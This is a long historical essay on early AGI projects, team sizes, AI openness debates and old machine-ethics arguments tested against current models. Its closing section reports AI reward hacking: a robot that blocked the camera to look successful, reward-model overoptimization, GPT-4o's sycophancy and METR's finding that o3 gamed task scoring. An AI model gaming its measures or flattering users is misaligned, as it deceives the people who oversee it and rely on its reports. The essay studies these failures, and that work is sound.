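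The Singularity Institute formally launched the Flare language in July 2001, and Yudkowsky announced that Dmitriy Myshkin would lead the volunteers. In *Goals of Flare* (2001), the language's designers expected to solve problems "that cannot realistically be solved in any other language", but admitted that at least nine-tenths of the difficulty of self-improving AI had little to do with programming languages. A few months before the launch, Tymes had objected that the plan credited Flare with solving various problems before anyone had specified what Flare was. Nobody ever built an AI with Flare. Its designers considered Python about as good as a language written in plain text could get, and most AI researchers now work in Python.

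By 2004 the institute had a few staff and very little money. Its director wrote in *The SIAI Voice* (Emerson, 2004) that it aimed to produce "the world's first artificial general intelligence" and had two confirmed members of its development team, including Yudkowsky. He described its architecture, which grew out of the one in Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, as "close to completion", but the institute would not start building until it had also finished a theory of how to make the AI friendly. Emerson was looking for donors to match up to $10,000 in gifts towards a subsistence salary for Yudkowsky. The donations he listed for March and April come to about $9,000, including $7,000 from one person.

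Emerson sent would-be recruits to a page called *So You Want to be a Seed AI Programmer*. Yudkowsky wrote there that a deeper theory would let the project get by with fewer people, but that "those few people will have to be brilliant" (quoted in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*). He thought some people who had understood his published theory on the first try were still not good enough to join.

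The team never formed. In 2001 Yudkowsky guessed that an AI would surpass people around 2008 or 2010. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) appeared after those dates and contains no project to build one. It covers research on Friendly AI theory, an annual conference, fundraising and recruitment. An extra $500,000 a year would have paid for two more researchers, among other things. GiveWell (2011), a charity evaluator, interviewed the institute that February and recorded four full-time employees with salaries of $36,000 to $80,000. The hope of a small, brilliant team survived in another form in *Building toward a Friendly AI team* (about 2012), which set out a plan to find people with enough mathematical ability, teach them about AI risk, try them out for three months and keep the best few.

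The institute never assembled its team or began the project, so its history is only weak evidence that such a team would have failed. It is better evidence of how well Yudkowsky could judge an untested design. He thought in 2000 that the theory had arrived, but the institute was still finishing it four years later. A program that learned the number three and played tic-tac-toe would have been a small early test, and he had already listed the steps. Garfinkel similarly concludes that Yudkowsky was overconfident, though he says he picked his examples for their weakness and had not properly read *Levels*.

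### Goertzel and Voss

After Webmind, where up to 45 people had worked on AI, Goertzel's company Novamente supported a much smaller team with paid projects for customers. Some of the team's code went into OpenCog, an open-source framework for AGI. By 2010 he and a few colleagues had a 900-page book about their design, which dated from about 1996, and had programmed perhaps 40% of the design. He warned that 40% of a brain does not do 40% of what a whole brain does. His team had also written much of that 40% because customers needed it, rather than because it was the best foundation for AGI.

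He believed the rest was mainly a matter of money. He wanted 33 people, including ten AI programmers, five engineers to make OpenCog run well on many machines, five roboticists and five people to build a virtual world. In the United States, this would cost about $5 million a year, or $25 million over five years, after which he expected to have an "AGI toddler". Salaries came to $4.3 million a year, which left only about a seventh of the budget for computers and offices, because he thought existing hardware was enough. He thought he could do the project for about $10 million if he hired mostly in cheaper countries.

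Goertzel never got to test this with the dedicated project he had budgeted. In 2017 another of his companies, SingularityNET, raised about $36 million by selling digital tokens, more than he had asked for in 2010, but it spent the money on an online market for AI services as well as on OpenCog. His team went on to rewrite OpenCog from the ground up and still has not produced an AI with a toddler's abilities, so a shortage of money was probably not the main problem.

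In 2007 Goertzel gave a talk about AGI to researchers at Google. Google co-founder Larry Page had said publicly that an AI could exist within a few years. In *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?* (2007), Goertzel explained why he doubted that the company was secretly working on an AGI. He may well have been right at the time, but within ten years Google had bought DeepMind and its own researchers had invented the Transformer.

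Much less is public about the size and budget of Voss's company. It began in 2001 with the aim of building a general learning system. By the end of the decade, its technology had become SmartAction, a service that answers telephone calls for businesses. Voss later started another company, Aigo, to continue the work. SmartAction had paying customers, which the Singularity Institute's AI project never had, but answering calls is the sort of narrow application that Voss had set out to go beyond.

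Each of the three teams was small, had little money and was committed to a design that its founder had largely worked out in advance. Any of these might explain what went wrong, so the cause is hard to identify. The history of AlexNet helps to separate these explanations.

### Three authors and two gaming cards

The 2012 AlexNet paper has three authors, all at the University of Toronto. They trained the network in five or six days on two video-game graphics cards, which together cost about $1,000. Goertzel and the Singularity Institute could each have bought the same cards, and the Institute was paying more than that every week in salaries. Like the AGI projects, AlexNet came from a small team with little money, but its team let a large network learn from a great many examples instead of designing a mind.

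The next few landmark systems came from teams nearly as small. The counts below come from the systems' own papers, and the costs cover only the final training run.

| System | Named contributors | Hardware or cost |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 3 | 2 gaming cards for about 6 days |
| Transformer (2017) | 8 | 8 graphics chips for 3.5 days |
| GPT-1 (2018) | 4 | 8 graphics chips for a month |
| GPT-2 (2019) | 6 | About $43,000 |
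| GPT-3 (2020) | 31 | Several million dollars, by outside estimates |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Nearly 300 | More than $100 million, according to Sam Altman |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | About 200 | $5.6 million |
| Gemini 2.5 (2025) | More than 3,000 | Not published |

Author lists are a crude measure of team size. GPT-4's list includes lawyers and product managers, and the early lists omit almost everyone whose work the researchers relied on. AlexNet learned from 1.2 million labelled pictures in ImageNet, a collection whose Stanford and Princeton creators had paid nearly 49,000 people online to sort pictures into categories. The Transformer researchers worked at Google, which could pay for their failed experiments. Even so, changes in who gets listed can't fully explain a rise from four names to more than 3,000 in seven years.

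The early enthusiasts usually treated three claims as one: that small teams have the important ideas, that they build the leading system, and that they need little money to do it. The table supports only the claim about ideas for the whole period. Two researchers published the LSTM and eight published the Transformer, which fits the expectation that major ideas would come from a handful of people. The Chinchilla paper, the source of the other large gain, has 22 authors. That is still a small group, but it trained more than 400 models to establish the result, which few small groups could have afforded.

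Small teams also built leading language models until about 2019. Four people made GPT-1 in 2018, and someone grading the lists then might have given the small-team view a fairly good mark. But those four worked for OpenAI, whose backers had pledged a billion dollars when it opened in 2015. From GPT-3 on, developers found that they could get much better results by doing similar things on a far larger scale, and the teams grew along with the computers. This should have greatly surprised anyone who believed in the basement scenario, in which the decisive step is an insight that a few people keep to themselves.

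The claim about money has held up worst. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon together spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). The top figures for their 2026 plans in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) add up to about $740 billion. At that rate, the four companies would spend Goertzel's $25 million in about 18 minutes. Much of this money pays for computers that serve customers, so GPT-4's cost of over $100 million is a better guide to the price of building a frontier model, though that figure is now several years old.

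*The Plan to Singularity* contains one estimate on the right scale. Yudkowsky repeated a joke by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays, and 0.3 Manhattan projects". Three-tenths of the Manhattan Project would cost roughly $10 billion in today's money, about 30,000 times Yudkowsky's own budget. He hoped that earlier researchers had already done part of the work and that he could supply much of the remaining genius himself.

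### Shane Legg and DeepMind

One member of these circles, Shane Legg, helped to found DeepMind, a leading laboratory. He had earlier worked for Goertzel at Webmind. In *The Future Is Extropian*, Axios, a former administrator of the Extropians list, recalls working with Legg at Voss's company sometime between 2001 and 2003, though this is one person's memory. Legg then left start-ups for a doctorate in Switzerland with Marcus Hutter, who had devised a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent. His thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, won a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute. In 2009 he met Demis Hassabis at University College London, where both were studying the brain, and they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman the following year.

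The lists' network also helped DeepMind raise money. Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation to the institute's conference, the Singularity Summit, according to *DeepMind and Google*, a magazine history of the company. He gave a talk there about what AI could learn from the brain, but he mainly wanted a minute with the investor Peter Thiel. According to Business Insider, citing a New York Times report, he knew that Thiel loved chess and talked to him about the different strengths of the bishop and the knight. Thiel agreed to meet the founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, credits Yudkowsky with helping to connect Thiel with the company and with inspiring one of its founders.

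The lists deserve some credit for this. Their members took AGI seriously when most academics avoided the subject, and the lists put ambitious people in touch with each other and with a rich investor. The Singularity Institute's largest contribution to AI progress may have been a conference, although the institute had come to fear that progress.

DeepMind's success gives much less support to the lists' technical ideas. The company became known in 2013 for a program that learned to play Atari video games from the screen images. The program combined a neural network with reinforcement learning, both of which came from university research rather than from the designs of Goertzel, Voss or Yudkowsky. Legg was not one of the seven people who wrote the paper about it. Thiel was also a major donor to the Singularity Institute, so having a rich backer does not by itself explain the difference between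 the two organisations.

DeepMind also did not stay small. Google bought it in 2014, and AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol two years later, ran on chips Google had designed. By 2025 the merged laboratory, Google DeepMind, had about 6,000 employees. Many other people on the lists wanted to build AGI and did not help found anything like DeepMind, so this one success is poor evidence of how a new team would do.

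### How small a team can be now

DeepSeek is probably the best recent argument for lean laboratories. The paper on its V3 model lists about 200 names, compared with more than 500 for Meta's Llama 3, and V3 matched or beat Llama 3 with a tenth of the compute. But the $5.6 million in the table covers only the rental of 2,048 chips for the final training run. DeepSeek says the figure excludes earlier research and experiments, and buying a cluster like that would cost tens of millions of dollars. DeepSeek could also draw on a wealthy hedge fund with the same founder, and V3 was an enormous project by the standards of the early lists.

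Some newer companies have few employees but a lot of money or computing power. Safe Superintelligence, which one of AlexNet's authors co-founded, had about ten employees when it raised a billion dollars in September 2024. Axios reported in *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (August 2026) that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was leaving with several top researchers to start Discovery Loop. They plan to build a system that automates AI research and to use it first to improve its own design. Discovery Loop is the closest project so far to the basement scenario, but it has computing power from Google and money from venture capitalists. A competitor, Recursive Superintelligence, has raised hundreds of millions of dollars.

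Investors are betting that a few people with the right AI can do the work of many, and a striking example has now come from outside AI research. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof consists of 17 million lines of code that a computer can check step by step. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but said that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

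Yudkowsky had imagined that one or a few people would write an AI that would do extraordinary things. In this case, a large company spent billions of dollars on the AI, and one person used it to do something extraordinary. If AI systems become as good at AI research as Claude has become at mathematics, a small team might build a leading system again. The team would need a better research AI than its rivals have, or a better idea of how to use the same one, as well as chips to train the new system. Today the companies that own the best research AIs also own or rent most of the chips, and they sell their coding tools to almost anyone who pays, including each other. As long as that continues, a small team that relies on those tools has no obvious advantage over the thousands of people who built them.

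## Openness: what was planned and what was published

A small team can do more when others publish what they have learned, and for a while Yudkowsky planned to publish nearly everything. On 1 January 2000, he announced *The Plan to Singularity*, with a target date of 2010. He hoped a shared core program would start an AI industry, and he planned to make it open source, so that anyone could read, use and change the code.

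Yudkowsky compared this program to the protocols underneath the web and wanted volunteers to test and improve it. He expected a good idea to mean more work for a closed project but to attract more programmers to an open one. He wrote that if Lenat had published EURISKO's code, a thousand programmers would be playing with it.

Yudkowsky wanted openness because he thought it was fast. He feared that nanotechnology weapons might destroy humanity, and he wanted AI to arrive first. If hostile laws obstructed the project, it could move to Australia "or, if necessary, China", or continue underground with anonymous contributors. But he did not plan to keep the final stage open. Once the AI seemed ready to surpass people, the institute would "quietly" rent the best computer available and run the AI there.

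The plan to develop in the open did not last long. After founding the institute, Yudkowsky switched to a private team and, at least for the time being, gave up open source.

### Three reasons against open source

In July 2001, someone signing as "Reason" asked why the institute did not put a project on SourceForge, a website where volunteers shared code. Yudkowsky replied that the institute might open-source some of its tools, but that an AI was the wrong kind of project for open source. He said he had learned this from essays by Eric Raymond, a programmer who wrote about why open source works. *The Plan to Singularity* had quoted the same essays in favour of openness.

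Yudkowsky argued that open source works best when people already understand what they are building. Linux, for instance, came after earlier versions of Unix. His argument has held up well, as volunteers have been good at rebuilding systems that a company had already shown to be possible. In August 2019, two Brown University graduates trained their own copy of the full GPT-2 while OpenAI was still withholding it. A volunteer group called EleutherAI then set out to rebuild GPT-3, but its largest model had 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3.

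Yudkowsky also thought an open project could hardly get started without running code that did something impressive, and that an AI might need a great deal of programming before it did anything. He was right about what attracts volunteers. Meta gave researchers the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had leaked them. In March a Bulgarian programmer, Georgi Gerganov, wrote a program that ran the model on a laptop, and more than a thousand people have since contributed to the program. But the AI needed much less programming than he thought it might. The code that defines GPT-2's network is under 200 lines. The volunteers had been waiting for a trained network, and somebody with a lot of computers had to pay for the training.

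Yudkowsky's remaining reason was that loosely connected volunteers could not build an AI, at least in its early stages, because the work needed a very close team. The best test is probably BLOOM, an open model that more than a thousand researchers worked on in 2021 and 2022. They finished it, which counts against him. But a small core of engineers ran the training on one French supercomputer, and the model did not lead the field. Companies also control the training of their leading models centrally, though with hundreds or thousands of staff rather than the handful he had in mind.

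He was mostly right that volunteers would not build the leading AI, but he left out what is now the most obvious reason, which is that volunteers can't easily donate a hundred million dollars' worth of computing the way they can donate their time and code.

None of the three reasons concerned danger. Yudkowsky was still arguing, as Tymes had been that April, about which method would get an AI built. The safety argument for secrecy became institute policy in 2018, when MIRI, as the institute was by then called, announced that it would keep most new results private by default, partly because they might help others build a dangerous AI sooner.

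### Openness as a safeguard

Goertzel moved in the opposite direction. He kept his code closed in 2002 but released part of it as OpenCog in 2008. Goertzel (2010) writes in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* that his company and the Singularity Institute jointly provided the first funding. He became the institute's Director of Research, though OpenCog was the only research he directed there. The arrangement faded after the institute changed leaders. OpenCog never produced the AGI he hoped for, but it did test open development, with early support from an institute that had rejected that approach for its own AI.

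*Project details for OpenCog* (ferrouswheel, 2009) described OpenCog as a common platform for building and sharing AI programs. The long-term goal was to speed up beneficial AGI, which included developing safety tools. The case for such a project depends on showing both that openness speeds up the work and that it makes the result safer.

Bill Hibbard, the Wisconsin computer scientist, cared mainly about safety. He and the OpenCog developers both presented papers at a workshop of the AGI-08 conference in March 2008. In *Open Source AI*, Hibbard argued that anyone who builds a superhuman AI is in effect acting for all of humanity, as a government acts for its citizens, and will be very tempted to serve themselves instead. He wrote that publishing the design would let everyone else check whether they had done so, and would let many people search for errors. Yudkowsky hoped to prove mathematically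 that an AI would stay friendly. Hibbard doubted that anyone could, and added that proposed proofs often contain mistakes too and that publication is the best way to find them.

The obvious objection was that an open design would also help malicious people. Hibbard replied that well-meaning people should succeed first, and that their AIs could then stop the harmful ones. He expected progress to be gradual enough for the public to get used to weaker systems, such as talking user interfaces, and to demand a say. He also rejected the comparison with nuclear weapons, whose details governments keep secret. He argued that leaders gain little by using a nuclear weapon, but that a small group would gain power every time it used a superhuman AI.

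Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, were less certain. They distrusted any elite that claimed to know what was best for everyone, and pointed out that a closed group's leaders can be replaced, its work seized or its members lured away. They accepted that terrorists might copy an open AGI, but noted that terrorists made little use of the plentiful dangerous knowledge that was already public, apparently because such groups seldom included people who could turn published science into working machines. They called their reasons "qualitative" and did not claim to have settled the question.

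### What the laboratories published

These arguments were mostly about source code. Nick Bostrom, who had written for the Extropians list, later wrote *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, which treats openness about code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals as separate choices. He thought more openness would mostly do good in the short term but have complex longer-term effects. For today's systems, one also has to distinguish the trained weights from the code that produced them. Companies opened and closed each of these at different times.

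| Layer | Where it was open | How OpenAI closed it |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Google's Transformer paper (2017), OpenAI's GPT-3 paper (2020) | The GPT-4 report (2023) left out the model's size and design |
| Code | TensorFlow (2015) and PyTorch (2017), general tools for neural networks that are still open | No training code for GPT-3 (2020) |
| Datasets | ImageNet (2009) | No release of GPT-2's training text (2019), no description of GPT-4's (2023) |
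| Trained weights | Google's BERT (2018), GPT-2 after a delay (2019) | Paid access to GPT-3 on OpenAI's own servers instead (2020) |
| Training methods | Kaplan's rule (2020), DeepMind's Chinchilla (2022) | No details for GPT-4 (2023), very few for o1 (2024) |

OpenAI's change of course is the clearest because the company first promised openness. When it launched in December 2015, its founders said they would encourage researchers to publish their papers and code, and would share any patents with the world.

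Some of OpenAI's founders had doubts about openness within weeks. The blogger Scott Alexander had argued in an essay, "Should AI Be Open?", that openness would be dangerous if AI improved suddenly, because someone careless or malicious might be the first to build a powerful system. Somebody sent the essay to Elon Musk, one of the founders. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied in January 2016 that the company should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He thought it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing was useful for recruitment in the meantime. OpenAI published these emails in 2024, after Musk sued it.

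In its 2018 charter, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. In February 2019, it announced GPT-2 but held back the full model because people might use it to produce deceptive text. It released the full model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. It kept GPT-3's weights private. The GPT-4 report gave both competition and safety as reasons for leaving out technical details, and Sutskever told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time. He said of the earlier openness, "We were wrong." In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of two smaller models, its first open language models since GPT-2.

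Because safety and profit both favoured secrecy, we can't tell from OpenAI's record how much each one mattered. But other companies' positions tend to match their business interests. James (2026), in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, reports that 25 companies signed a letter supporting open weights, and that none of them sells access to a closed frontier model. The signatories include makers of chips and servers, which can sell more hardware if good models are free. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign.

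### How long a secret lasts

At the end of 2026 the best models are closed, and the best open ones come from China and are some months behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the delay for each major open release, from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well to the day anyone could download the open model's weights.

| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
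|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 175 |

By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, because a month had passed since its release. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. Private models inside the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier, so the true gap is probably larger. The gap also varies by skill. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found a larger gap in cybersecurity than Raschka found for most of these models overall.

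DeepSeek-R1, the most informative case, came out 130 days after OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI had explained very little about how it trained o1 and hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek still built a comparable model, then published both the weights and the method. In January 2017, Hibbard had copied a remark by Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, into *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, his running list of links and writings. Ng said that data were a defensible barrier but better algorithms would put a competitor ahead by only a year or so, and OpenAI's lead over DeepSeek with o1 was shorter than that.

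Ng's point about data also applies to what companies still withhold. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the recipe for its training data. Kimi's announcement of K3.1 Pro says that Moonshot used much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task, but it doesn't give enough detail for anyone to repeat the work. *The Plan to Singularity* had adopted the standard definition of open source, which requires the source code. By that definition, an open-weight model is more like a finished program that anyone may copy and alter. *Artificial Intelligence Needs Open-Access Knowledgebase Contents* (Sandewall, 2008) had asked for openness in the knowledge an AI draws on, which was closer to what companies now withhold than most of the argument about code was.

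This weakens Hibbard's hope that many people would find the errors. A programmer can find a mistake by reading a design, but nobody can do that by reading billions of trained numbers. Outsiders can still learn a good deal by testing an open model and studying its internals, much more than they can with a closed one. But they can't trace a strange behaviour back to training examples they have never seen.

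Hibbard did better on the pace of change. As he expected, people got used to talking computers well before anyone built a superhuman AI. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2016), his reply to Alexander's essay, he also correctly expected that only a few institutions would be able to afford the most capable systems. He was wrong about who would be open. In 2008 he thought democratic governments would win the race with an open design, because no other institution had comparable resources. But American companies lead with closed designs, and most of the strongest open models come from China, which is not a democracy. In 2016 he cited DeepMind's published work as a sign that the best researchers preferred openness. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months.

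Goertzel and Pitt's argument about terrorists applies much better to papers than to model weights, because a paper is useful only to someone who can build what it describes, while a downloaded model already works. Because of this risk, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks in a test of exploiting real software flaws, and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, K3, had solved 33.3%. An open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test, so Moonshot's cuts lowered the best score available to a hacker with a downloaded model by only about five points. Nobody can recall an open model after people have copied it, whereas a company can withdraw a closed one or block a user.

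Secrecy seems to give a few months of protection, which is useful if defenders use the time to fix the flaws that a new model can find. Those months would matter far more in a foom, where rivals might never catch up with a project three months ahead. Yudkowsky's later case for secrecy and Hibbard's case against it both depend on how fast AI improves near human level, but the delays measured so far come from a period of fast but fairly steady progress.

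A company can also lose part of its lead just by serving customers, because anyone who can question a closed model can collect its answers and train another model on them. The early arguments missed this risk, though Goertzel and Pitt did worry about defectors and takeovers. A November joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models rests on abilities extracted from American ones.

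### Did openness speed things up?

Openness may have sped up progress, since researchers published almost everything during the years when neural networks took off. The Transformer and Chinchilla papers gave competitors the two largest efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured. If Google had kept the Transformer secret, OpenAI would at least have had to find something similar itself before building GPT-1.

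But nobody knows how long that would have taken. Computing power, investment and the number of researchers all grew over the same years, and there is no comparison case in which the laboratories kept their papers to themselves. AI also kept improving quickly after GPT-4, when the leading companies were publishing much less. Openness may never have mattered much, or companies may still have been using ideas from the open years, or researchers may have carried new ideas with them when they changed jobs. Progress may also have caused the secrecy, since companies had more reason to keep secrets once their models were worth billions of dollars.

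The progress of open models is just as hard to interpret. If the House committee is right, open models improved partly because their developers could learn from closed models built by others. The delays Raschka reports show when open models caught up, but not how much of that progress came from copying and how much from independent invention.

There is better evidence that publishing a method helps people imitate it. DeepSeek needed about four months to match o1 without access to OpenAI's method. Within days of R1's release, a group at Berkeley used DeepSeek's published method to train a small model that learned to check its own answers in a number game, for about $30. Training such a small model is much easier than training R1, so the two times are not directly comparable, but the Berkeley group clearly saved itself a lot of searching. Whether publishing also speeds up the leading laboratories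 is harder to measure, because the closed laboratories no longer publish which ideas they put into their best models.

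## Early arguments about machine ethics, tested on today's models

Members of the early lists argued for years about whether a powerful AI might do harm even if nobody misused it, but they had no system to test. Researchers can now use real models to check four claims from those arguments: that human values are too complex for a machine to grasp, that a machine will game whatever its makers use to measure those values, that AIs develop unwanted drives nobody gave them, and that an AGI will be safe only if somebody proves it safe before building it.

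### A mind that does not put itself first

*Creating Friendly AI*, from June 2001, is about AIs that can make plans in the real world and might quickly become far more capable than people. Yudkowsky ruled out any safeguard that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because such a safeguard would stop working as the AI improved.

He split the task into three problems. "Content" meant getting the AI to decide a particular case correctly, "acquisition" meant building an AI that could learn what is good, and "structure" meant building one that wanted to learn it. He thought acquisition was probably harder than structure, but researchers would have to solve it anyway to make an AI intelligent enough to be dangerous. Only structure was unique to Friendly AI. Programmers would almost certainly make mistakes, so the AI had to see their corrections as helping it reach its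 own goals.

Yudkowsky was fairly hopeful about machine ethics because he believed that a mind is selfish only if something makes it so. Evolution made animals' goals self-centered because individuals are what survive and reproduce. An AI has no such history, so he expected it to value its own parts only as tools, much as a person values a computer. He reasoned similarly about revenge. An AI might calculate that retaliating would help in some situation, but it would have no reason to make retaliation an instinct, since a machine that takes two billion steps a second has time to think the question through each time.

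He wrote that such complex instincts "don't materialize in source code". He guaranteed that an AI trying to exterminate humanity would not make speeches about how people, like the dinosaurs, had become obsolete.

By June 2006 Yudkowsky had disowned the book, telling Bill Hibbard that he couldn't think of any positive proposal in it that he would still call correct. He did stand by some of its criticisms of other people's methods. Hibbard's method was one of Yudkowsky's main targets.

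### Smiles as a measure of happiness

Hibbard wanted to give machines values instead of rules. In *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design*, he argued that any set of laws contains ambiguities that only an intelligent judge can resolve. If the machine is the judge, the laws don't restrain it, and if people are the judges, a much more intelligent machine will create more hard cases than they can handle.

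He described an alternative in 2001. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build this ability into more intelligent machines as their basic emotions. Reinforcement learning would use human happiness to reward whatever the machine had just done and unhappiness to discourage it.

In May 2003 Yudkowsky objected that a drug could satisfy such a machine's goal, and so could "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" with happy faces. He added that the design would seem to work while the AI was too weak to replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose if it tried. Hibbard replied that an intelligent mind learns a model of the world and uses it to predict the long-term effects of its actions. He argued that such a mind would connect happiness with family, friends,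 health and freedom. He compared it to a baby, whose love for its mother starts with warmth and milk and grows into something much richer.

The argument resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky used Hibbard's proposal as an example of failure in a book chapter and asked whether the AI would fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) that this scenario required an AI clever enough to control a galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face.

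Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could tell molecular smileys from human smiles, but doubted that it would sort them into "smile" and "not a smile" as Hibbard would. If pictures had only nine pixels, each black or white, there would be 2^9, or 512, possible pictures, and 2^512 ways to divide them into smiles and everything else. If people labelled 100 of the pictures, each of the other 412 could still go in either group, so 2^412 divisions would fit every label. How the machine generalises determines which one it learns. The labels come from a world without molecular smileys, so they don't determine how to classify one. Yudkowsky thought that "a neural network the size of a planet" would have the same problem.

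Hibbard had already changed his design by then. His 2004 paper, which he quoted to Yudkowsky, described two learning processes. One would keep updating its definition of happiness according to whether people agreed with it, and the other would learn to act in ways that produced happiness under that definition. He asked Yudkowsky to attack a strong version in which the machine also counted a dead person as maximally unhappy, so that it would gain nothing by killing unhappy people. Yudkowsky called these additions "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic", because the machine could now manufacture signs of agreement instead of smiles.

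Hibbard admitted a different mistake in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012). He wrote that the AI he had proposed would alter people to make them easier to satisfy. He still rejected the smiley argument but considered it moot. That December, he became a research associate at Yudkowsky's institute.

### What happened when companies tried it

Companies now train language models in a way that closely resembles Hibbard's 2004 design. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, including Shane Legg, introduced the modern version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). People compare two examples of a system's behaviour, a network learns to predict which they will prefer, and the system learns to do what that network scores highly. The network and the system continue learning together, as Hibbard had suggested.

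One simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it quickly learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that people watching the video thought it had succeeded.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large model in place of human judges, trained smaller models to imitate its judgements, and then trained a language model to get high scores from the smaller models. At first the large model's scores rose too. With more training the smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's scores levelled off and then fell. In the reinforcement learning runs, the large model's score followed the formula d(α − β log d), where d measures how far training has moved the language model from its starting point, and α and β are constants that depend on the smaller model. As d grows, the negative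 term eventually outweighs the positive one.

Larger imitators gave better results before the decline began. Hibbard was right that a better recogniser of human approval helps, but it can still fail under enough optimisation pressure, as Yudkowsky argued.

In April 2025, OpenAI came close to testing the original 2001 proposal on the public. It released an update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI (2025) explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

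*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, reports more deliberate cheating. OpenAI's o3 gamed the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at one set of AI research tasks, where it could usually see exactly how the scoring worked, and in 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%) at a broader set of mostly software tasks. This suggests that gaming depends heavily on opportunity. The claim that "a trained proxy will be gamed" has held up very well as a warning against relying on a single measure, though it is too strong as a statement about every attempt.

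Hibbard deserves credit for choosing reinforcement learning. In 2006 Yudkowsky told him that it was "not the true Way", but companies now use it to train every leading model.

### Did anyone say machines would not understand?

Shane Legg partly agreed with both sides. Yudkowsky had repeated his criticism of Hibbard in *Magical Categories*, a 2008 post on Overcoming Bias. In the comments, Legg wrote that intelligence requires the ability to form deep, reliable abstractions, so a superintelligent machine would never mistake smiling faces for happy people. He thought it might still fill the world with smiley faces if that was its goal.

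Today's language models can explain the difference between a smile and happiness, and they can discuss hard moral cases about as sensibly as many people. In *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett read Yudkowsky and his colleagues as having thought it would be very hard to produce a function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones about as well as people do. GPT-4 came close to being such a function, and anyone could ask it questions. Barnett concluded that this part of the problem had turned out easier than they expected. He did not say that they had expected AIs to remain ignorant of human values, and he accepted that people still had to make an AI act on what it knew.

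Yudkowsky and his colleague Rob Bensinger replied that the hard part had always been making a superintelligence care about what people value. They took for granted that it would learn those values, as it would learn anything else about the world.

*Creating Friendly AI* supports this reply, since it treated learning what is good as something any dangerous AI could do. It also considered an AI that is asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis and turns the solar system into computers to do so. Yudkowsky pointed out that everyone who hears this story knows the AI's action is unfriendly, and that an AI which fully understood that judgement might not need clumsy restrictions. In 2006 he told Hibbard that a superintelligence could tell smiley faces from real smiles.

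*Magical Categories* gives Barnett more support. In it, Yudkowsky wrote that the real problem of Friendly AI was "one of communication", because no training data could fully convey the boundaries of a category like "good". Solving it would require more than learning from labelled examples. His claim is about the difficulty of conveying the concept to an AI, as well as making the AI care about it.

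Others thought about the problem in the same way. In October 2009, Matt Mahoney discussed on SL4 how many bits a definition of friendliness would need. He was replying to a member who thought the number under discussion was impossible and hoped for something nearer 10^5 bits, about four pages of text. The draft essay *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default* defended the pessimistic view against Ben Goertzel, who had objected that the odds of a random mind being friendly were irrelevant because nobody planned to build one.

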